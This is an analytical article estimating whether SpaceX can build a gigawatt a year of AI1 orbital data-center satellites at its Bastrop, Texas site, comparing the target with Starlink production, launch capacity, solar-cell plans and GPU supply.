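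Five years may be too short an estimate for chips in orbit. Companies on the ground often replace working GPUs because newer ones do more with the same scarce electricity. A satellite's solar power costs almost nothing once the panels are in orbit, so SpaceX would have reason to keep old computers running as long as customers would pay for them. However, radiation and limited propellant shorten a satellite's useful life. A cap on the number of satellites would also favor early retirement, since an old satellite would occupy a place that a faster one could use. In its May letter, SpaceX mentions the satellite's design life but doesn't say how many years it is.

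If satellites last five years, adding 100 gigawatts a year would eventually support a fleet of 500 gigawatts. That would be 3.3 million AI1 satellites, more than three times the number SpaceX has applied for. A million satellites could provide 500 gigawatts only if they averaged 500 kilowatts of computing power each. At AI1's efficiency, a satellite that powerful would weigh about 7 tons and need about 2,000 square meters of solar array. SpaceX would have to make 200,000 of them a year, or one every two and a half minutes.

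Satellites that lasted longer would be more useful, but they would have to be even larger to stay under the same cap. If they lasted seven years, each would have to carry 700 kilowatts. SpaceX could instead ask for permission to operate more satellites.

SpaceX seems to expect larger satellites. The limit it has requested applies to the number of satellites, not their power, and SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S* says the company plans different versions of the hardware for different orbits. According to IBM, SpaceX showed plans in March that included an orbital data center longer than the 109-meter International Space Station, and suggested that later models could be larger still. AI1 is much smaller, so the production line for the 2027 target may need major changes within a few years if SpaceX pursues the 100-gigawatt goal.

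## How does that rate compare with Starlink production?

SpaceX already makes satellites faster than anyone else, and its 2027 target for AI1 is about twice the recent pace of Starlink production. The Starlink factory was making 70 satellites a week early this year, or 3,640 a year at that rate, while a gigawatt takes 6,670 to 8,330 AI1s. An AI1 is also much bigger than today's Starlink satellite, so a gigawatt's worth would weigh about seven times as much as a year of Starlink production and need about ten times as much solar array.

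### The Redmond factory

SpaceX builds Starlink satellites in Redmond, Washington, a suburb of Seattle. Musk announced the satellite internet project in Seattle in January 2015. SatNews reported in *SpaceX Takes on More Space On Earth with New Facility and Jobs* (2017) that the company had leased 40,625 square feet in a Redmond business park. According to Teslarati's *SpaceX expands near Seattle with new internet satellite development lab*, SpaceX planned to use the space as a research laboratory, ten minutes' drive from a 30,000-square-foot office it already had. Both of these early buildings date from before mass production, so their size does not indicate how large the factory is today.

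The size of the Redmond workforce isn't public either. SpaceX told investors only that it had 22,000 employees worldwide, according to GeekWire's *SpaceX is churning out 70 Starlink satellites a week in Redmond*.

SpaceX makes many of the parts for its Starlink satellites itself. In a progress report for 2025, Starlink credited its fast growth in capacity to this "vertical manufacturing" and to the reuse of Falcon 9 rockets. Factory footage that PCMag shared shows workers making components, assembling satellites and packing them for shipment.

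Making parts in-house lets engineers change a component and the line that installs it at the same time. But with this approach, SpaceX can't double its satellite output without doubling the output of every workshop that supplies the line. AI1 would be a partial exception, since Nvidia and its suppliers would have to expand production of its computer.

### Satellites built and satellites launched

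Reports often mix up how many satellites SpaceX makes and how many it launches. The main figures are these:

| Period | Satellites | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 120 | Launched, in two batches of 60 |
| 2020 | 120 a month, or 1,440 a year | Built, at the rate SpaceX stated |
| 2025 | More than 3,000 | Launched |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | 70 a week, or 3,640 a year | Built, on average |

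The 2020 rate comes from PCMag. In March 2020, Starlink vice president Jonathan Hofeller said Starlink's factory was building satellites up to four times faster than OneWeb's, then its closest competitor, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX Starlink factory building satellites four times faster than closest competitor*.

The evidence for the 2025 figure is weaker. AllMind, a news aggregator, reported the launch of the year's 3,000th Starlink satellite, apparently in late 2025, on a rocket carrying 29. The number is plausible because Starlink counted more than 120 Falcon 9 missions for V2 Mini satellites that year, and 3,000 satellites on 120 missions would average 25 per mission. A Falcon 9 carried close to that average, 24 satellites, from California on July 1, 2026, according to a headline on the page of Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super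 Heavy flight* (2026).

The figure of 3,640 satellites a year is an annualized rate, like Musk's gigawatt. SpaceX averaged 70 satellites a week for five months, or about 1,500 in total. A five-month average is still much better evidence than a rate scaled up from one good week.

The factory appears to have built Starlink satellites slightly faster than SpaceX launched them. SpaceX launched 78 times in the first half of 2026 and put 1,041 tons into orbit, mostly its own Starlink satellites. A current V2 Mini weighs about 575 kilograms, so 26 weeks of production at 70 a week would come to 1,820 satellites, or 1,047 tons. That is slightly more than everything SpaceX launched in those six months, including customers' payloads. Either SpaceX stored some of the satellites, production slowed after April, or the average satellite weighed less than 575 kilograms.

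Starlink output grew about two and a half times from 2020 to early 2026, or about 17 percent a year. The 2020 satellites weighed about 260 kilograms each, less than half as much as a V2 Mini, so the tonnage leaving Redmond rose between five and six times in about six years. SpaceX wants Gigasat, which has yet to make its first satellite, to reach seven times today's tonnage by the end of 2027.

### Starlink and AI1 side by side

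The table compares the Starlink satellite SpaceX now makes in volume, the larger V3 it has just begun to launch, and AI1 at the target rate. The solar areas of both Starlink models and the mass of V3 come from designs SpaceX described to the FCC in 2022, and V3 may have changed since.

| | Starlink V2 Mini | Starlink V3 | AI1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units a year | 3,640 (achieved, as an annualized rate) | About 1,000 in total by the second quarter of 2027 (planned) | 6,670 to 8,330 (derived from the target) |
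| Mass per unit | 575 kg (achieved) | About 2 tons (planned) | 1.7 to 2.1 tons (derived) |
| Tons a year | About 2,090 (derived) | About 2,000 for the first 1,000 satellites (derived) | 14,300 (derived) |
| Solar array per unit | About 105 square meters (achieved) | About 260 square meters (planned) | 600 square meters (derived) |
| Power per unit | About 26 kW from the array (derived) | About 65 kW from the array (derived) | 150 kW for the computer at peak (planned) |
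| Assembly site | Redmond (achieved) | Redmond (presumed) | Bastrop (planned) |

The V2 Mini column includes all 70 satellites Redmond made each week, though a few may have been other models, such as the satellites that connect directly to phones. The power figures for Starlink are estimates based on 250 watts per square meter of solar panel, the output reported for AI1.

SpaceX would have to make 1.8 times as many AI1s as it makes Starlink satellites at the lower count, and 2.3 times as many at the higher count. Compared with the about 3,000 satellites launched in 2025, the ratios are 2.2 and 2.8. By mass, the target is 6.8 times the current production rate. If AI1 weighs 3 tons, as in the calculation SpaceX sent the FCC in May, the ratio rises to almost 10 at the lower count.

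Total mass would grow more than the number of satellites because SpaceX would make 1.8 times as many satellites, each weighing 3.7 times as much. Total solar array area would grow even more, since each satellite would carry 5.7 times the area. At its current pace, Redmond uses about 0.38 square kilometers of array a year, while a gigawatt of AI1s would take 4. SpaceX already launches about 95 megawatts of solar panels a year on Starlink, a tenth of what Gigasat would need.

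Each ratio affects a different part of the operation. The number of satellites sets the pace of final assembly, where SpaceX isn't far off. At 70 a week, working around the clock, a Starlink satellite leaves the line every 144 minutes, while an AI1 would need to leave every 79 minutes at the lower count. Mass matters more for the rockets. Falcon rockets lift about 2,500 tons a year, according to Musk, so a gigawatt of AI1s would weigh almost six times as much as everything SpaceX now launches in a year. Solar area mostly affects cell suppliers and the floor space needed to make and fold the wings.

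Starlink sells bandwidth, so SpaceX has also been able to expand its capacity by improving the antennas and chips on each satellite. In 2025, Starlink added more than 270 terabits per second with about 3,000 satellites, or about 0.09 each. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, each V3 satellite should supply one terabit per second, which is 11 times as much for about three and a half times the weight. AI1 has less room for such gains because its target is in watts, and better chips don't reduce the area of solar panels that a gigawatt needs.

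### V3 as a rehearsal for AI1

V3 is a closer match for AI1 than the V2 Mini is. V3 and AI1 weigh about the same, both need Starship, and AI1 is planned to use V3's solar technology. If the Redmond factory could make V3s at the rate it now makes V2 Minis, it would ship about 7,300 tons a year, half of what the gigawatt target requires. SpaceX would then have most of the experience it needs, except in making the radiator and the computer.

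It is still a long way from that. The first V3s flew on July 24, when SpaceX loaded 20 of them onto Starship (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX's 13th Starship flight test launches with Starlink's next-gen satellites*). Starship released them on a suborbital path (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*), so they could only be tested briefly before they fell back to Earth.

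The first operational V3s reached orbit on September 28. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the mission was shorter than SpaceX had planned and that one engine on each stage shut down early. The rocket still delivered its 26 satellites, which have ten times the capacity of the current generation, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX completes Starship mission to launch first Starlink V3 satellites*. They didn't add that capacity immediately, because new satellites have to pass a series of checks before they enter service (CircleID, *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship*).

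Another 26 V3 satellites went up on November 13, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026), which was written before their planned release. Dinner reported that the batch would add a terabit of capacity, as much as ten launches of the older satellites. But a single V3 is rated at one terabit per second, so 26 should add about 26 terabits per second. That total fits the comparison with ten launches, since Starlink averaged a little over two terabits per second per launch in 2025.

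SpaceX must therefore have built at least 72 V3s by mid-November. Starship had flown only three times with V3s aboard, so the factory may be able to make far more. Whatever Redmond's production rate, V3 has not yet been proven in orbit as a high-volume product.

Musk said in August that Starlink needed roughly 1,000 V3s in orbit before customers would notice much improvement, and that he expected to get there in about the second quarter of 2027. Fierce Network, in *SpaceX shares big plans for global broadband*, reported the number as at least 1,000. If all 52 from the two orbital flights are working, SpaceX has to launch about 950 more by the end of June, or 29 a week. At 26 per flight, that would take 37 flights, more than one a week, though a full load would be larger and need fewer flights. Meeting that schedule would show that SpaceX can build and launch two-ton satellites at nearly a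 quarter of the weekly rate that AI1 requires.

SpaceX has applied to launch up to 100,000 V3 satellites, according to Fierce Network. If each lasted five to seven years, maintaining a fleet of that size would take 14,000 to 20,000 new satellites a year, weighing roughly 29,000 to 40,000 tons. That is at least twice the mass of a gigawatt of AI1s, and the two kinds of satellite would compete for the same Starship flights. The application only sets an upper limit, though, and SpaceX may never build that many.

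A third new satellite is due at about the same time. Shotwell told investors that SpaceX would start launching a second-generation satellite for mobile phones in 2027, and spoke of having perhaps ten times as many mobile satellites as it has today. It had about 600 in orbit at the end of June. SpaceX therefore plans to increase production of V3, introduce the mobile satellite and start AI1 in the same year that Gigasat is supposed to reach its target. The three satellites share many parts, so a shortage of solar cells or lasers could delay them all.

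### Is an AI satellite easier to make?

Musk argued in June that AI1 should be simpler than a Starlink satellite. He said it needs solar cells, a radiator and some laser links, but none of Starlink's "super complex antennas". The Miami Herald quoted him as saying that "the easier one to design for is the AI satellite."

He has a point about the antennas. A Starlink satellite crosses the sky at about 27,000 kilometers an hour and has to keep many radio beams aimed at customers below. It uses phased arrays, flat antennas that steer a beam by shifting the timing of the signal at each of many small elements, with no moving parts. Designing one takes custom chips, a lot of software and careful work to avoid interfering with other satellites. AI1 sends its results by laser to the Starlink network, so it can rely on that network for most of this.

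AI1's orbit helps too. A typical Starlink satellite passes in and out of Earth's shadow about 15 times a day, and its parts heat up and cool down each time, which cracks solder joints over the years. In near-constant sunlight, AI1 would go through far fewer of these cycles and need less battery capacity relative to its power.

However, AI1 would also need a much larger solar array, a liquid-cooled radiator and a computer that, at about half a ton, would weigh almost as much as an entire V2 Mini. These parts don't make Musk wrong about the design, since engineers understand pipes and pumps well and Nvidia is helping with the computer. An experienced antenna designer might well find AI1 simpler on paper.

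But a simple design can be hard to make in large numbers. An antenna's complexity lies mostly in its chips and circuit boards, which machines can produce and test quickly once the design is finished. A radiator is simple, but every unit has joints that can leak. If each radiator had 200 joints and one joint in 10,000 was bad, about 2 percent of the satellites would have a leak, or more than 130 a year at the target rate. Leak testing would also have to keep up with the production line.

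The wings are similarly hard to test. To check that a 70-meter satellite unfolds properly, technicians need a very long hall and a way to support the panels, which are built for weightlessness and could bend or break under their own weight. Engineers can do this for a prototype, but at 18 satellites a day, SpaceX would probably have to test the wings in sections or unfold only a sample of them.

AI1 satellites also differ from Starlink satellites in the price of their computers. A Starlink satellite is cheap enough for SpaceX to accept some failures, because it has thousands of others and can quickly launch a replacement. If the computer in AI1 cost $3 million, a plausible price for an Nvidia rack of this class, the roughly 365 satellites in the factory at any moment would contain about $1.1 billion of computers. SpaceX would want to install the computers as late as possible, to save money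 and to avoid leaving a working one idle in a satellite with a fault elsewhere.

Some of the production work is easier than it looks. Each computer would arrive as a finished unit that Nvidia's manufacturers had already tested. Running each one at full power for a day before shipment would take a continuous 2.7 megawatts, a modest load for a large factory.

SpaceX's own five-step manufacturing process, which it calls "The Algorithm" in its prospectus, also takes time. Engineers first question the requirements, then remove unnecessary parts and steps, improve what is left and speed it up. They automate last, and only proven processes. SpaceX has had years to go through those steps with Starlink in Redmond. AI1 has not flown yet, so SpaceX will have to either automate steps before it knows how well they work or rely on a lot of manual labor at first. Either way, the lack of complicated antennas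 won't save much time on the production line.

### Bastrop's terminals

At Bastrop, SpaceX has already shown that it can build a factory and increase its output quickly. The factory makes Starlink kits, each containing a user terminal (the flat antenna that a customer puts on a roof) and its accessories. It opened in July 2023, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink Texas factory capable of 4.68m terminals annually* (2024). It made its first million kits in about ten months, as Reim reported in *SpaceX Makes 1M Starlink Terminals At Texas Factory In 10 Months*. That is an average of about 23,000 kits a week.

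Production then roughly tripled. When the plant was less than two years old, a Starlink manager said in a company video that it made 15,000 kits a day, and SpaceX reported more than 70,000 a week, with over 1,000 workers. *Watch how SpaceX makes 15,000 Starlink satellite internet kits a day (video)* also quotes him describing how plastic pellets and raw aluminum come in at one end and finished kits leave at the other. The company also makes its own circuit boards at the site.

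Even that fast growth was slower than the announced capacity suggested. Advanced Television reported in September 2024 that the plant could make 90,000 terminals a week, but according to the later video, it was making just over 70,000. Production has probably passed 90,000 a week by now, because Starlink gained more than 1.7 million consumer subscribers in the second quarter of 2026, or about 130,000 a week. Nearly all of them would have needed a terminal, although some of the terminals could have come from stock or from former customers.

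By weight, the terminal line's output is close to what Gigasat has to produce. An antenna weighs about 3 kilograms, so 70,000 a week weigh about 210 tons, while a gigawatt of AI1s a year works out to about 275 tons a week. SpaceX can clearly move that much material through a factory in Bastrop.

A terminal is otherwise a poor model for a satellite. It is a consumer product with a few large parts, and SpaceX makes tens of thousands of identical units a week. At that volume, engineers can find a recurring fault within hours and see by the next day whether they have fixed it. At 18 satellites a day, SpaceX would need more than ten years to make as many AI1s as it makes terminals in a week. A faulty terminal also costs SpaceX little more than a replacement and postage, and a terminal never has to survive a launch or get rid of 150 kilowatts of heat.

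SpaceX's experience hiring people and starting up production lines at that site should carry over. But most of the people who know how to build satellites quickly are in Redmond, more than 1,700 miles away. SpaceX will have to move some of them to Texas or train new workers, while Redmond needs its own staff for V3.

### Amazon's factory

The nearest comparison for a new satellite factory is Amazon's plant in Kirkland, a few miles from Redmond. It makes satellites for Amazon Leo, a competitor to Starlink. Amazon first planned to build up to four satellites a day there, then raised the peak to five, which it said was possible because its engineers had developed faster ways to test hardware. At that peak, Kirkland would make half as many satellites as Redmond does now, and little more than a quarter of the 18 a day that Gigasat needs.

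In May 2026, Amazon vice president Rajeev Badyal said the Kirkland factory could make "tens of satellites a week", up from one a month just over a year earlier, according to GeekWire. He didn't give an exact number, but the planned peak of five a day is 25 to 35 a week, so the factory may have been close to it. Such fast growth is encouraging for SpaceX, which has far more experience than Amazon had. But Gigasat would have to reach 128 a week with a heavier satellite, and it would have less than six months to do so if production starts in the second half of 2027.

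Amazon has also found that making satellites faster doesn't immediately put more of them in orbit. It had a little more than 300 in orbit in May and, as GeekWire reported in August, close to 400 by late July. The number grew by fewer than ten a week over about ten weeks, although by then the factory could make several times as many.

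## What will the Bastrop site make, and how much of it has been built?

If fully built, the Bastrop site would turn purified silicon into finished AI satellites. Today it makes Starlink terminals, and SpaceX has been building a solar cell factory there since spring 2026. As of June, SpaceX had not started the building where it would make the satellites, and there is still no clear public sign that it has.

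### From raw silicon to finished satellites

SpaceX plans to make the silicon wafers for its solar cells in a new building beside the cell factory, Cooke reported in June. The plant would melt purified silicon at about 1,400°C, slowly pull a large crystal, called an ingot, out of the melt and saw it into wafers less than a fifth of a millimeter thick. Chinese companies make nearly all the world's wafers, so having its own plant would protect SpaceX from tariffs and export bans. SpaceX could also cut thinner wafers to save weight. But wafers are the hardest product to justify on cost, because Chinese factories can make far more than the world buys and have often sold them at a loss. SpaceX would also still need a supplier of purified silicon.

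The cell factory then treats each wafer with chemicals and hot gases so that light drives a current through it, and prints metal contacts on the surface. Making its own cells lets SpaceX design them for orbit while keeping costs close to those of rooftop panels. But a flaw in the cells might appear only after months of radiation and heat. At the target rate, if that took six months, SpaceX would already have made about 3,300 satellites with the same flawed cells.

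Circuit boards, which are sheets of resin and glass fiber with copper wiring, connect the chips in a terminal or in a satellite's control systems. With a board plant on site, engineers can test a new design without waiting for a supplier. But the plant has to keep production high to pay for itself, and it produces wastewater containing acids and copper.

The site's silicon components are mostly chips that arrive bare and need to be packaged, or wired up and sealed for protection. SpaceX plans to use panel-level packaging, which handles many chips at once on a large rectangular panel. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To SpaceX* (2025) also lists a laboratory for finding out why chips fail. Basenor's *SpaceX Is Building a 10 GW Solar Factory in Bastrop, Texas* (2026), a blog post from a shop that sells Tesla accessories,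 reports that the first packaging line is for the radio chips in Starlink terminals. SpaceX began installing the line's equipment in April and hoped to start production by the end of 2026. The packaging work doesn't reduce SpaceX's dependence on Nvidia for AI1's processors, and SpaceX plans to make chips from scratch at the planned Terafab.

The terminal line is the only one already running at scale, and SpaceX is expanding it. Damien Barrera, its senior tax manager, told Bastrop County that SpaceX would invest $855 million to make more next-generation kits, according to Cutshall and Sprague (2026), in *Bastrop*. He expected the total to pass 10 million kits by the end of 2026. That total must include earlier years' output, since even 15,000 kits a day is only about 5.5 million a year. SpaceX also plans to make gateways, the ground stations that connect Starlink satellites to the internet.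 Gateways are more useful for AI1 than home terminals are, because its results have to reach the ground.

In the last building, technicians would assemble the arrays, radiator, computer and lasers into a satellite, then test it under vibration and in a vacuum. Trucks could take it to SpaceX's launch site at Starbase, on the Texas coast, in a day. The trip from Redmond is more than 2,000 miles. None of the planned lines is specifically for radiators, the part with the least history of mass production, so SpaceX will presumably make them in the satellite building or buy them.

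Having all the production lines on one site makes it easier to fix problems that involve more than one line, but a flood or a long power cut could stop them all at once. SpaceX can reduce that risk by keeping outside suppliers for cells and boards, which other companies make in huge quantities.

### What stands in late 2026

Texas requires owners to register most commercial building projects with the state, which checks that people with disabilities can use the buildings. The filings are a useful record of the site, but their dates are usually planned ones and their costs can be far too low. For the original terminal factory, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2022) lists a cost of $2 million for 606,000 square feet, or about $3 per square foot, which is far too little to build a factory.

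Together with local reporting, the filings give this picture:

| Building | Floor area in square feet | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Original terminal factory | 606,000 | In use since 2023 |
| Addition to the terminal factory | 700,000 | Due in August 2025, state file closed |
| Parking garage | 157,000 | Under construction in March, due in January 2027 |
| Solar cell factory | 1.1 to 2 million, depending on the report | Under construction |
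| Ingot and wafer plant | No firm figure | Planned, with one weak report of construction |
| Satellite factory | No firm figure | Not started in June, no confirmed start since |

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists the addition. The department's separate *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) covers 500,000 square feet of the addition's interior, where work was due for completion in February 2026. Another state filing covers an 80,000-square-foot office expansion. The interior and office filings both describe work inside the existing complex, so adding their areas to the total would count some floors twice.

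The Real Deal's *SpaceX’s Bastrop factory ballooning, as Musk tightens grip east of Austin* (2026) reported in March that the existing plant was roughly 1.1 million square feet and could grow to 1.6 million. That is consistent with SpaceX's 2025 promise to Texas to add a million square feet over three years. The article listed the garage at only 50,000 square feet, compared with 157,321 in the state filing, perhaps because the article counted one of three levels.

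On these figures, SpaceX has built about 1.3 million square feet, or 12 percent of the 11 million it has talked about. Finishing the cell factory would raise the share to 22 to 30 percent. Nearly all the floor space in use serves Starlink customers on the ground.

*SpaceX well into building out 1M sf Bastrop solar cell factory* (Cooke, 2026) reported that the cell factory is due south of the terminal plant and was well into construction in May. Basenor dates the start of construction to late March and describes crews installing equipment in April and May. That seems very early, and Basenor may have confused the cell factory with the chip packaging line. Basenor's post also calls the project a "solar cell and wafer production facility", which is weak evidence that work on the wafer plant has begun.

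### Has SpaceX started the satellite factory?

By August, SpaceX's website described the company as "building the Gigasat Factory". This was true of the site as a whole, because the cell factory was going up, but it doesn't show that crews had started on the satellite building. That same month, Musk still described Bastrop as the place where SpaceX makes its internet kits, in a statement quoted in *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, from the Office of the Texas Governor.

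The state filings don't settle the question. Zabalist's *SpaceX*, an online index of Texas construction filings, lists 17 that name the company as owner, 14 of them in Bastrop. All 17 together cover 3.65 million square feet. The terminal factory, its addition, the interior work and the garage account for about 2 million. If the cell factory is among the rest, it takes up at least 1.1 million more. That leaves at most about half a million for everything else, including projects in south Texas, which is little room for a large satellite factory. If the index doesn't include the cell factory, it could also be missing a satellite factory.

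SpaceX's newest filing, from October 2026, could be for the satellite factory, but the date alone doesn't show that. Zabalist also warns that a filing doesn't prove any work on site.

SpaceX could also start making AI satellites in a building it already has. Jin (2026), in *Тут собирают спутники Starlink*, reported in August that the company would rebuild interiors at the Bastrop plant from September 2026 until the autumn of 2027. Jin describes Starlink satellites as made there in the headline, but mentions only components in the article. The renovation may be unrelated to AI1, but it is due to end close to when SpaceX wants its first AI satellites, and the 700,000-square-foot addition is large enough for an early production line.

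New construction could be quick too. The schedules in the filings allow nine months for the original factory and ten for the addition. At that pace, a satellite building of similar size begun in January 2027 would be ready in October or November, leaving very little time to speed up a new production line before the end of the year.

A lack of money is unlikely to delay construction. On its October 20 earnings call, SpaceX said capital spending would rise to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth quarter, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the call. At that rate, the $855 million terminal expansion equals about two days of spending. But the total covers the whole company, and much of it presumably goes to data centers on the ground. SpaceX also said it was confident of adding 10 gigawatts of computing power in 2027, which matches its plans for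 ground data centers and is ten times what it wants Gigasat to produce each year.

### Ten gigawatts of solar cells

The cell factory's reported capacity of 10 gigawatts a year comes from permit filings that Bloomberg obtained from the county. Tesla North's *SpaceX Files Permits for Giant Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026) and Mercom India's *SpaceX to Build 10 GW Solar Manufacturing Facility in Texas* drew on Bloomberg's report, so they don't confirm it independently. The filings are good evidence of what SpaceX intends to build, but not of how many working cells the factory will produce.

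Reports of the floor area vary more widely. County officials told Cooke's source it was 1.1 million square feet, while Connect CRE's *SpaceX Bastrop County Plant Could Reach 11M-SF* gives 1.5 million and ev.careers' *Where History Pulled the Trigger* gives about 2 million. The lowest figure might cover one of the building's two production floors and the highest both, but this wouldn't explain the 1.5 million. The plans may instead have changed between reports.

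The factory would have far more capacity than the 2027 target requires. At 250 watts per square meter, a gigawatt of AI1 satellites needs 4 square kilometers of solar array. If SpaceX rated its cells by their output in orbit, 10 gigawatts of them would cover 40 square kilometers. Manufacturers normally rate cells under weaker light, equal to strong sunshine on the ground. Ten gigawatts of cells rated that way would produce up to 13.6 gigawatts in orbit and cover about 54 square kilometers.

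Gigasat could meet its first target with a tenth of the cell factory's capacity or less. If each satellite needed a fifth more array than calculated, and a tenth of the cells failed inspection, SpaceX would still use about 13 percent of the capacity. That leaves a comfortable margin for the trouble a new factory will probably have at first. If the factory were finished late, SpaceX could buy cells elsewhere, since a gigawatt is well under 1 percent of the world's annual output.

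Next-generation Starlink satellites, which Tesla North's report mentions as another use for the cells, wouldn't use up the difference. Even 20,000 Starlink V3s a year, enough to maintain a fleet of 100,000, would need only 1.3 gigawatts of arrays. The first gigawatt of AI satellites, with the same allowances as before, would bring the total to between 2.6 and 2.8 gigawatts.

The size makes more sense given Musk's goal of 10 gigawatts a year from the satellites by the end of 2028. SpaceX might also use some of the cells to power data centers on the ground. Basenor reports that Musk wants SpaceX and Tesla each to be able to make 100 gigawatts of solar equipment a year in the United States within three years. Tesla is planning its own $10.1 billion cell factory near Houston, according to Fox Business' *Tesla files plans for proposed $10.1B Texas solar manufacturing plant*, so it shouldn't need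 cells from Bastrop.

### How big is 11 million square feet?

At full size, Gigasat would have about 10 percent more floor space than Tesla's factory near Austin, which Connect CRE puts at 10 million square feet, and about 11 times as much as Starfactory, the roughly million-square-foot plant where SpaceX builds Starship in south Texas. If Connect CRE's figure is right, a 1.6-million-square-foot plant in Bastrop would be 16 percent of the size of Tesla's, although The Real Deal wrote in March that the two would be comparable.

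Gigasat looks far less efficient than Tesla's factory when measured by floor area per unit of annual output. At 6,670 satellites a year, its 11 million square feet would come to about 1,650 square feet per satellite. Tesla's factory can make more than 375,000 vehicles a year, so it uses about 27 square feet for each.

The comparison is misleading because much of Gigasat would not be used to make the first 6,670 satellites. The Starlink lines take up about 1.5 million square feet. The cell factory also serves Starlink and has room for ten times the target. If the full site eventually made 10 gigawatts of AI1s a year, the area per satellite would fall to 165 square feet, even if no one worked more efficiently. Tesla's total leaves out the floor space of the companies that supply its steel and many of its parts.

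Final assembly needs much less room. If each satellite gets 2,000 square feet, a square about 14 meters on a side, the roughly 365 satellites inside at any moment would need 730,000 square feet. Vacuum chambers, parts storage and a hall for unfolding the wings would add to that, but a building of one or two million square feet might well be enough for the 2027 rate. SpaceX could therefore fall far short of its 11 million square feet and still have enough space for the first gigawatt.

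### Public money and jobs

The known public support for SpaceX in Bastrop is small compared with what the company is investing, and it went to Starlink rather than AI satellites. In March 2025, Texas awarded SpaceX $17.3 million toward a $280 million expansion of chip packaging and related work. The state expected more than 400 jobs, so the award comes to at most about $43,000 per job.

On May 26, 2026, county commissioners nominated the $855 million terminal expansion for a separate state program. Elgin Courier's *SpaceX closer to $855M Starlink expansion* (2026) and Cutshall and Sprague reported that the program refunds $7,500 in state sales tax per job, up to $3.75 million. That maximum covers 500 jobs. If SpaceX receives the full amount, the two awards will total about $21 million, less than 2 percent of the investment they support.

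A tax exemption for inventory could be worth more. In December 2024, the county backed SpaceX's bid to designate the factory a foreign trade zone, according to Community Impact (2024). The designation would exempt SpaceX from local property tax on imported parts and on goods held for export. AI satellites would make the exemption much more valuable because each contains an expensive computer. A property tax of 1.5 percent on the roughly $1.1 billion of computers in a busy satellite factory would be about $16 million a year. SpaceX would save this only if it won the designation, the satellite factory was inside the zone and the computers came from abroad. It could also save much of the tax by installing the computers late in assembly.

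Elgin Courier's *SpaceX expansion wins county support amid community concerns* (2026) reported that some residents questioned the incentives at the May meeting while others praised the project's effect on the economy. Commissioners replied that their vote approved no local tax breaks or building permits and only let SpaceX apply to the state. That is a fair answer about the vote, but Bastrop County adopted rules in July that let it consider tax abatements case by case, so residents may have to debate local tax breaks later.

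The site had nearly 1,600 workers in June and could soon have more than 2,000, according to Connect CRE. SpaceX told the county it had already met the state program's requirement to fill 35 percent of its jobs with local people. The solar and satellite lines could need many more workers. Tesla promises over 9,700 permanent jobs in the application for its planned solar factory, although that plant may be much larger than SpaceX's.

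### Power, water and traffic

No reliable public figures show how much electricity or water the full site would use. The wafer plant could be one of the largest users of power. Pulling silicon crystals takes roughly 30 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and a watt of solar cells needs about 2 grams of silicon. If the plant supplied all 10 gigawatts of cells, it would pull 20,000 tons of crystal a year, and that step alone would draw nearly 70 megawatts on average. At the gigawatt target, it would draw about 7 megawatts. The cell factory would also need a lot of power to run its furnaces and keep its air clean.

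Water is a more local concern, because the site is near the Colorado River. Cell and circuit board factories rinse their products many times and have to remove acids and metals from the water before releasing it. Residents asked SpaceX questions at a state environmental meeting in March 2023, before the first factory opened. Elgin Courier (2023) quoted a Starlink production manager at the meeting as saying the company was "really excited to join the Bastrop community", but the quote doesn't address wastewater.

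State regulators have since fined Musk's businesses over wastewater along the river, Cooke reported in May. Several of those businesses operate near Bastrop, and Cooke didn't link the fines to the SpaceX factory. The fines are a reason to watch how SpaceX handles wastewater from the new production lines, but they aren't evidence that this plant has polluted the river. SpaceX has obtained county approval for better stormwater drainage, but that handles rain running off roofs and parking lots, not wastewater from the factories.

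The Real Deal's March report also mentioned concerns about traffic. Shipping finished satellites would add little. Even if each AI1 needed its own truck, 18 trucks would leave each day, far fewer than the vehicles carrying 2,000 workers to and from the site. Construction traffic could be heavier and would last for years if SpaceX builds out the whole site.

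## Can chips, rockets and licenses keep pace with the factory?

Rockets are the most likely of the three to hold SpaceX back in 2027. Launching a gigawatt of AI1 satellites a year would take at least 143 Starship flights, and Starship flew only four times between May and mid-November 2026. SpaceX can probably get enough processors, although Nvidia is still adapting its computer for orbit. The satellite license is no longer an obstacle, because the FCC approved up to a million satellites on November 25.

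### Half a million processors

Each AI1 satellite carries 72 GPUs, so building 6,670 satellites a year takes about 480,000 GPUs and 240,000 CPUs. At the higher count of 8,330 satellites, the factory would need about 600,000 GPUs.

SpaceX plans to buy far more than that for the 10 gigawatts of computing power it expects to add on the ground in 2027. If 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs draw about 150 kilowatts on the ground too, 10 gigawatts would power 4.8 million GPUs. The satellites would need even fewer in 2027, since production would still be speeding up. If production rose steadily, SpaceX could build 830 to 1,670 satellites by the end of the year. They would need 60,000 to 120,000 GPUs, at most 2.5 percent of the ground total.

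In the August webcast, Musk told investors that SpaceX had an understanding with Nvidia that it would get "a very significant percent of their GPUs next year," according to SpaceX's transcript. An understanding is weaker than a contract, and he was answering a question about data centers on the ground. But a company that buys millions of GPUs can divert 100,000 of them to satellites.

Getting the chips in the right form is harder, because the satellites need Kyber Galaxy, the space version of Nvidia's Kyber computer, which Nvidia was still designing in December 2026. To meet the target rate, Nvidia's manufacturers would have to deliver about 560 of these computers a month by the end of 2027.

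### The reported order for 6,000 racks

A report in November suggested that SpaceX had already ordered enough racks for most of a gigawatt. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027* (2026) says the racks are intended for a data center in space, alongside a planned deployment of one gigawatt. At AI1's peak of 150 kilowatts each, 6,000 racks would total 0.9 gigawatts, or 0.72 gigawatts at the average of 120 kilowatts.

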